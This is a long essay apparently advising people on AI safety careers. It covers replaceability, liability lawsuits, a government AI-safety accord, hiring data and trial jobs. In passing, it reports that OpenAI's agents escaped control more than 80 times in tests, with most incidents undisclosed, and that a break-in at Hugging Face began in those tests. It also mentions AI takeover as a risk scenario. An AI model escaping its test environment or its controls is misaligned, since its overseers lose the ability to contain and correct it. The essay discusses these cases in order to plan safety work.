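The warnings from Britain and the United States point to strong demand for defenders, but how much good one new defender does also depends on who would otherwise fill the job, and how soon. Suppose a hospital offers an engineer a three-year job running its defences. If he turned it down, the post would stay empty for six months and then go to someone 90% as good. By taking it, he adds half a year of work plus a tenth of the remaining two and a half years, or 0.75 years in total, which is a quarter of the time he spends in the job. At a hospital that could find nobody else, he would add all three years.

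He might add more by changing something many organisations use. The NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, so the problem is partly that managers don't pay for measures experts already know about. An engineer who persuaded a supplier to remove permanent credentials from its hospital software would help every hospital that installed the next version, including those that would never have hired a specialist.

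The need for human defenders could also fall. According to Martin's November report on the rise in attacks, David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Once they are, organisations will need fewer people for routine monitoring. They will still need people to decide what an automated defence may shut down, since a system that isolates the wrong hospital machine could harm patients.

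### Enforcing laws that already exist

Besides drafting new AI laws, the product-liability lawyer could investigate AI companies for a government, sue them on behalf of people they have harmed, or advise them on what they might be liable for. California's case against OpenAI shows how quickly some of this work can move.

OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records his formal demand for information at the end of that month. He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, and didn't need a new law to do it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he relied on California's ban on unfair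 business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights the public shares.

The investigation may already have produced useful information. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. If Bonta is right, his complaint revealed more than 50 others before any court ruled. Such information can reach regulators and rival companies in time to matter in a fast scenario. A final judgment may come too late because trials and appeals often take years, although a judge can sometimes order a company to change its conduct before trial.

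The case also shows where legal skill could make a difference. Bonta is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalty would be $400,000. If a judge instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, it would be $5 billion. The orders Bonta wants could matter more than either sum, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

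Much may depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta called it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals, but if every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted the attack. Whoever wins, lawyers at other AI companies can already warn them that they will find it harder to claim surprise if their own agents escape.

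### Where liability stops working

Liability makes companies more careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. It works best for harms a company could afford to pay for, such as most fraud and data theft.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $20 billion would be well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If it cared only about money, it would leave the safeguard out. If the accident were a takeover by AI systems, the company might not face lawsuits at all, because the courts might no longer exist.

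The lawyer's experience is therefore most useful in slow and misuse-dominated scenarios, in which companies face many smaller harms and courts have time to build up rules case by case. In a fast scenario, she could apply the same knowledge to measures that take effect before an accident. For example, a legislature could require companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the companies' safeguards, although the law would still have to pass in time.

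One more lawyer may also be easy to replace, since at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California filed its case. OpenAI can hire good lawyers too, and part of each side's spending only cancels out the other's work. The lawyer would probably add most on a question few colleagues can handle, such as whether a test environment was defective in the way a car's brakes can be. She would have to learn how the environment worked, but that would take much less time than becoming an AI researcher.

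A separate case concerns how far an AI company can limit a government's use of its models. Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

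This dispute matters for scenarios in which a few people use AI to take or keep power, which can happen quickly. A company may also need to alter a model after release to correct dangerous behaviour, so a ruling that treats this ability as a threat could discourage a useful safeguard. The two courts reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that legal arguments can change the result. But the two-to-one vote does not show that one more lawyer would have changed it, since a company with this much at stake can already pay for excellent ones.

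### Policy on a four-month deadline

Policy professionals design rules and institutions, check whether they work, and advise the officials who run them. 80,000 Hours has long ranked AI governance and policy at or near the top of its recommended careers. That ranking covers the whole path, and posts within it differ enormously in how much influence they offer and how soon.

At the end of September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to the first deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

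| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments |

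The last of these deadlines falls only about four months after the signing, so policy can move quickly enough for a fast scenario when companies agree to it. But the agreement requires little of them, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms partly as telling the companies to police themselves. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

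Whether the audits reduce risk depends on details that someone still has to work out. The auditors might see a company's internal records or only a summary the company prepared. They might report to the board, the government or the public. Anthropic redacted material from METR's assessment, which shows why these details matter. Unlike METR, which works unpaid, the auditors under the accord will work for the companies that hire them.

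Suppose a policy adviser proposes that auditors must see unredacted evidence. One in ten such proposals succeeds, and three times out of four somebody else would have made the same proposal. Her work raises the chance of the rule by 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points. That could still be a very good use of a month, since the rule would cover several of the leading AI developers. But this works only if the people drafting the terms listen to her. Someone who starts a master's degree in public policy next autumn will arrive long after the deadlines, though perhaps in time to help turn the accord into law.

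### Should plans for early AGI rely on governments?

In late 2022, Siméon Campos, who works on AI safety and governance, made an influential argument against relying on governments. He was 70% confident that national policy would not have strong positive effects if AGI arrived before 2030. He thought advocates would first have to change public opinion and then persuade politicians to act on it, which would probably take more than seven years in the United States.

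He therefore advised people who expected early AGI to focus on the companies trying to build it. Fewer than 15 were seriously trying, some of their staff already worried about the risks, and one convinced researcher could change a company's work without waiting for a vote. He also saw an opportunity with the few firms that made advanced chips, because they might agree to build safety mechanisms into the chips. If AGI came later, he saw more value in working with national governments, because more companies would have joined the race and some governments would probably be running their own projects.

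One reader replied that governments could shape AI without building it. Private companies had developed many of the tools for attacking and defending computer networks, but states came to fund and direct the most powerful operations. The reader also cited the European Union's draft AI Act, which would require developers of general-purpose AI to manage risks and keep records.

Campos answered that only strong rules, such as requiring companies to cut their most capable models off from outside networks during training, would reduce the risk of extinction much. He expected governments to avoid such rules. He argued that officials can sometimes do something ambitious when few voters are watching, but that when an issue is prominent they take the smallest step that satisfies the public and the main interest groups. He thought national policy could usually, at most, stop governments from making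 things worse or do something mildly good. He made a partial exception for the EU, which he thought was less tied to voters' daily worries.

Events since then support parts of both positions. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the White House and California both took up AI safety within four years of Campos's post, sooner than he expected. But the accord looks much like the small step he predicted. It also weakens his distinction between corporate and national policy, because its main provisions concern the companies' own teams, auditors and boards. Someone who helps a company write good internal standards is doing the corporate work Campos recommended, even if a government asked for it.

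His advice is more useful as a test of particular plans. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should be wary of a plan that needs a new federal law, then regulations under that law, then a court decision to enforce them. If each stage takes two years, the law won't take full effect until the end of 2032. A plan to improve the terms of an audit that is about to start avoids this delay.

Campos also warned that policy work can do harm. People who explain why AI is dangerous also have to explain why it is powerful, and a government may respond by racing to build it first. He thought this was especially likely if officials worried mainly about misuse, because they might decide it was safest to get AGI before a rival did. A novelist replied that the idea was already public and that silence would only leave people unprepared. Campos limited his advice to a time when governments knew little about AGI.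 That time has clearly passed, but warnings could still encourage a race, so a policy adviser has to consider how officials will react to a warning as well as whether it is true.

### The case for ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject many of the assumptions behind fast-scenario planning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if models improve quickly, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

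Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI developers are badly placed to prevent misuse. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email to a company's accounts department, the request usually doesn't show whether they are a supplier or a thief. An email filter, a bank or the accounts department has more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such attempts would concentrate power, and that a single failure could then affect everyone.

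If they are right, the three careers in this section look much better. The security engineer would work where most of the protection has to come from, and the lawyer would have years to improve the rules as cases came in. The attacks of autumn 2026 partly support their view. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper, but the NCSC still thought that familiar precautions would stop nearly all of them.

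Their critics point out that AI can become dangerous before it spreads through the whole economy. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argued that people in cautious professions were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. More importantly, an AI company can automate its own research while hospitals and courts are still deciding what to do. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that adoption inside an AI company can be very fast. The break-in at Hugging Face also casts some doubt on the idea that outside institutions can provide most of the protection, because it started inside a developer's own tests.

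The disagreement matters less for some jobs than for others. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of Kokotajlo's colleagues agreed that transparency and auditing are beneficial and that governments need to be able to follow what AI companies are doing. The lawyer could therefore work on auditors' access to evidence without first deciding who is right about the pace of AI. Her work would have high transfer if the rules came into force soon enough. The value of drafting detailed rules for how hospitals adopt AI over the next 15 years would depend much more on Narayanan and Kapoor being right.

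Resilience also depends on surviving the first failure. A hospital that loses its records to an attack can restore them from a backup, and other hospitals can learn from its mistake. People could not recover this way from an AI system that had taken control of the institutions they would need to do so. Even someone who finds *AI as Normal Technology* mostly convincing therefore has reason to want some people working on fast scenarios.

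## How can a person tell where they are needed?

Someone who decides to work on a fast scenario still has to find an employer or a project that can use them. Job advertisements, surveys of leaders and interviews with hiring managers give a rough idea of which skills are scarce in AI safety. This evidence is better on technical research than on policy and law, and it goes out of date quickly.

### What employers advertise

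80,000 Hours runs a job board for work that it thinks could do a lot of good. In 2026 an analyst counted the skills listed in 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared there between March 2023 and March 2026. Research appeared in 43% of them, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21%, and operations and information security in 19% each. Many postings listed more than one skill, and the mix of skills depended heavily on the employer.

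| Group of postings | Number | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Leadership posts at any employer | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

This should encourage the security engineer, since almost half of the AI companies' postings listed his main skill. The lawyer has less reason for encouragement, since only 44 postings, or about 15 a year, listed legal skills. But 27 of those also listed policy, as did 890 postings altogether, so she would find far more openings as a policy specialist who knows liability law.

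These figures count vacancies but don't measure shortages, since a skill can appear in hundreds of postings and still have plenty of good applicants. A few employers also dominate the totals. Anthropic placed 253 of the 645 company postings, and the UK AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 from public institutions. One posting can lead to several hires, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising. The board leaves out jobs that its staff don't know about or don't think promising, which could include some of the government legal work that would suit the lawyer best.

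### Many juniors and few supervisors

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents, projected in spring 2026 that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year. The job board carried about 520 research postings a year, so there may be four or five new fellows for each posting. The true ratio could be lower, because hiring has probably grown and some fellows already have jobs, or higher for beginners, because many of the postings would not suit them.

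AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) lists every job that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Of the 69 jobs, 46% had an explicitly senior title and 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers. Eight organisations are a small sample, and most of the remaining titles did not indicate seniority.

To look into the reasons, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They told him that the main constraint on technical organisations was often a lack of senior people to supervise juniors, even where there was money to hire. Suppose each senior researcher can supervise four juniors. An organisation with five seniors can then take 20 juniors. A twenty-first would get poor supervision or take supervision time from the others, but a sixth senior would make room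 for four more juniors.

Employers in this position hire people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues. The 24-year-old graduate is therefore competing in the most crowded part of the field. She might be more useful as a research manager, who helps other people's projects run well. The review describes good research managers as particularly hard to find, and they don't have to be great researchers.

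AI tools seem to be making the problem worse. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed a program badly, while juniors often accept the result. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A doctorate that ended in 2031 would help the graduate much more if it taught her to choose research questions and supervise others than if it only made her faster at running experiments.

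No one has tested how reliable such forecasts are. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, an earlier MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on 31 interviews from the first half of 2024. When a reader asked how well that report had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked. His impression was that its broad categories of researcher were still useful but that employers' priorities were shifting.

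### Jobs that stay open

For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations described whom they struggled to hire. Outside research, four groups stood out: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The published summary doesn't include how many leaders named each group, so readers can't tell which shortage is worst.

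The review also reports a shortage of senior operations staff, who run everything an organisation does besides its main work, and field-builders, who recruit and train newcomers. Grantmakers are scarce too. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Communications jobs are concentrated in nonprofits. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers described their ideal communications lead as someone who had already produced good work for particular audiences and managed large budgets. They wanted policy leads who had worked directly with government and could turn technical research into clear memos. The article ends by recommending BlueDot's free 30-hour introductory course, so BlueDot has some interest in concluding that outsiders mainly lack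 knowledge of the field.

Yet these employers receive plenty of applications. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further. Posts still stayed open for months, and one senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article about hiring problems, so people who had struggled were probably more likely to take part.

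Employers can have many applicants and still struggle to fill a post if they want an unusual combination of qualities. Suppose a post requires management experience, a good knowledge of AI safety and the ability to work unsupervised, and one applicant in ten meets each requirement. If the three are unrelated, only one applicant in a thousand meets them all, and a pool of 670 will often contain nobody suitable. An applicant who has two of the three can greatly improve her chances by acquiring the third.

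For the lawyer, the third is probably knowledge of AI safety. According to the leaders in the 2025 survey, a course or fellowship can provide enough of it for jobs outside technical research, and one to three years of policy experience, which can include legal work, is plenty for a policy job. But fellowships can be hard to get into. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers for summer 2026. Among those who chose the policy and strategy track, whether or not they also chose other tracks, the figure was 3.8%.

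Applicants find this frustrating. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why excellent candidates struggled to find work on problems that were supposedly short of people. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that a problem can need more people while the organisations working on it lack the managers to take them on. Nick answered that funders should then pay for more managers and more training. Another reader compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers.

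Both sides have a point. Barnes is right that hiring faster than managers can cope with may produce worse work. But someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know whether anyone has a place for them, and they can learn little about that from the claim that AI safety needs more people.

### What shortages can't show

Employers can advertise only the jobs that somebody pays for, so a promising organisation with no funding places no advertisements. The review estimates that Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and there are whole groups of projects it doesn't fund.

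Job postings can reflect funders' forecasts, which matters for anyone who uses job data to choose a scenario. Suppose a large funder expects transformative AI by 2030 and supports groups that can act before then. Those groups advertise, and the job boards fill with work suited to a fast scenario. The lawyer would be wrong to treat these postings as new evidence that transformative AI will arrive soon, because they result from the funder's forecast. If she has already taken that forecast into account, she would be counting it twice.

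A job can also be hard to fill for reasons unrelated to its importance, such as low pay, a required security clearance, or a move to Washington or Brussels. Suppose one post is worth 2 units of impact a year and would otherwise stay empty, while another is worth 50 and has a runner-up who is 90% as good. Taking the first adds 2 units a year and taking the second adds 5, even though only the first employer has a shortage.

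The reports are less independent than they look, and several that agree may draw on the same few conversations. The review warns that most of it rests on a few people and organisations that publish a lot, particularly MATS and staff at Coefficient Giving. MATS trains researchers, so like BlueDot it has an interest in concluding that more training would help.

The evidence is weakest for policy. The review found almost no public information on what policy organisations need, and Teichman did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. His interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, and that people learn this mostly by working in it. That favours the lawyer if she has worked with legislators, but the evidence comes from only a handful of people.

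### How advice moves people

Career advice changes the shortages it describes. 80,000 Hours has more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers. If one in a thousand responded to the 2025 survey by training as a chief of staff, more than 500 people would be looking for such jobs, but each of the 38 leaders probably needs only one or two of them.

Advice in the effective altruism movement about where people are needed has changed several times. One commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* recalled that in 2015 the advice, in caricature, was to earn to give as a software developer or management consultant. In November that year, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) called for fewer people to earn to give and more to work directly on the most important problems. Another commenter said that by 2018 the greatest need had shifted from web developers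 to AI strategy researchers, and then to operations staff.

The phrase "talent gap" misled many people. *The career and the community* (2019) describes talented graduates who heard that the movement was short of talent, failed to find jobs in it and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame, and explained in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* that fields are rarely short of talent in general and usually lack specific skills.

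The need for people in a role can change quickly, as it did in operations. In *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, Todd and Duda (2018) ranked operations management among the movement's highest-impact roles. 80,000 Hours later added a note saying that the article and other efforts had drawn more people into operations, leaving fewer vacancies and more competition for them.

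By early 2022 some people thought the shortage of operations staff had returned. A recruiter at a large funder could name more than ten organisations struggling to hire them. But someone who had hired for remote organisations had never noticed a shortage, even in 2018. He saw two or three highly skilled candidates per hiring round then, and about ten by 2022. Both accounts could be true if the shortage mostly affected senior posts and offices in expensive cities. In that case, "operations" was too broad a category to guide career choices.

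In 2026, people in AI safety are again asking for operations staff, now usually called generalists. At least three posts in mid-April discussed how hard it is to hire them, and BlueDot held an online event called *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its ten-week autumn programme, due to end on 4 December, less than eight months after those posts.

Suppose employers have 50 vacancies for generalists and create 20 more each year. A public appeal persuades 100 people a year to start two years of training. When the first group finishes, there are 90 vacancies, so 10 of them don't get a job. A year later, those 10 and another 100 compete for 20 new posts. Anyone who already had the skills when the appeal went out had a good chance of a job, but most people who started training a year later did not.

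The commenter who recalled the advice of 2015 concluded that whatever 80,000 Hours recommended would almost certainly not be his best option by the time he was ready for it. A staff member there thought this was much too strong, because the organisation already tried to allow for changes over that time. The commenter's rule fits short courses that anyone can take, but it applies less well to skills that take many years to acquire, such as working in government or supervising researchers.

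News of a shortage is therefore most useful to people who already have most of what employers want. The security engineer can apply for jobs at AI companies this month. The graduate should be warier of retraining for a role just because a newsletter reported a shortage, particularly if thousands of other people could retrain for it too.

### Applying for jobs in more than one scenario

General reports can't show whether a particular person is wanted, but applying for jobs can provide some evidence. The lawyer could apply for one job helping to write rules for auditing AI companies, which might matter in a fast scenario, and another drafting liability law, which suits a slow one. An offer would be evidence of her fit for that job. It would be almost no evidence of the job's leverage, because employers compare candidates with each other and don't compare their own project with other projects.

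In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one person recorded spending 22 hours on a single application to MATS, 13 of them on separate applications to individual mentors. If an application takes 20 hours and has a 5% chance of success, an applicant spends an average of 400 hours per offer. A two-year job is about 4,000 hours of work, so applying is worthwhile if the job would be more than 10% better than the applicant's alternative. Most serious differences in fit or leverage are larger than 10%.

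A rejection from a very selective programme should change a person's mind only slightly. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that she is well suited to policy research. A fellowship accepts 15% of suitable applicants and 2% of unsuitable ones, or about 6% overall. A rejection would lower the probability that she is suited only to 27%, while an acceptance would raise it to 76%.

Five rejections would bring it down to about 17%, but only if each programme judged her independently. They may all have disliked the same badly written statement. Selection is also noisy. MATS (2026) found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

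Early rejections can also reflect gaps that are easy to fix. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* describes a highly skilled newcomer who applied for a chief of staff post at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and was rejected in the first round. The newcomer understood why only after attending a conference and learning how people in the field think. Employers rarely explain their decisions, so it is worth asking someone in the field to read an application before sending it.

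### Short trials

The lawyer can estimate the value of trying out audit policy before she does it. Suppose she would achieve 5 units in liability law. She gives herself a 25% chance of being excellent at audit policy, where she would achieve 10, and otherwise expects to achieve 2. The expected value of audit policy is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, so without more evidence she should choose liability law.

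If a trial could show for certain whether she was excellent, she would switch a quarter of the time and her expected impact would rise to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25. Even a trial that was wrong a fifth of the time would raise it to about 5.6, a gain of 11%. A month-long trial would make up for the lost time within five years if it raised her impact by only about 2%.

The trial should resemble the job. In a discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), someone who wanted to hire generalists doubted the common advice to write publicly. He thought applicants should show success at the work they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. The lawyer's job would involve writing, so she could draft a rule on what evidence auditors may see and ask people who negotiate such rules to criticise it. The security engineer could spend a month on contract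 testing the barriers around an AI company's agents.

The right length for a trial depends on what it is meant to test. Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted four-week trials so they could assess more people. Others found that even three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. A month may be enough for the graduate to learn whether she likes managing projects, but not whether she could lead a research programme. A good trial also gives her a reference from someone employers trust, which may help her more than another qualification.

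### Questions for an employer

An employer who has made an offer can often say how much difference the candidate would make. The lawyer could ask these questions.

| Question | An answer that strengthens the case | An answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| If I said no, who would do this work, and from when? | Nobody for at least six months | An equally good finalist, next week |
| What would that person do otherwise? | Other valuable work on AI risk | Work with little effect on the risk |
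| What stops you from hiring two people? | They can't find a second good candidate | They have money for only one post and several good candidates |
| Would you need this job if AI companies automated their research in 2028, and if they still hadn't by 2036? | Yes in both cases | Only in the case she thinks less likely |

If the employer answers the third question by saying that nobody can supervise a second person, the lawyer adds most by needing little supervision or learning to supervise others.

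Employers want the candidate to accept their offer, so they may exaggerate how much they need her. Questions about past events are harder to answer with flattery. She could ask how many finalists there were, whether the employer would have offered any of the others the job, and how long the last vacancy stayed open. The employer shouldn't reveal private details about the runner-up, but can usually say what earlier runners-up went on to do.

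### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

People find it easy to explain away results they dislike. The lawyer may dismiss five rejections from audit jobs if she is excited about audits, or take one as proof that she isn't suited to the work if she hopes to stay in liability law. She is less likely to make either mistake if she writes down, before she applies, how she will respond to each possible result. In January 2027 she might set rules like these for the next six months.

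| Result by the end of June | What she will do |
|---|---|
| An employer offers her audit work and would otherwise leave the post empty | Take the job |
| An employer offers her audit work but has an equally good finalist whose other options would do little good | Prefer a liability job where she would be harder to replace |
| Two experienced policy advisers separately judge her draft rule well below professional standard | Stop applying for audit work |
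| Five employers reject her without comment | Have someone in the field review her application, then try three more |

How she responds to each kind of evidence should depend on how strong it is. Two experts who have read her work know more about her ability than five recruiters who may have spent 30 seconds on her CV, so she would change her plan in response to the experts' verdict but only her application in response to unexplained rejections. She also needs a deadline, because the demand she is responding to may not last. Six months gives most employers time to reply, though an employer with an eight-month hiring process would miss it.
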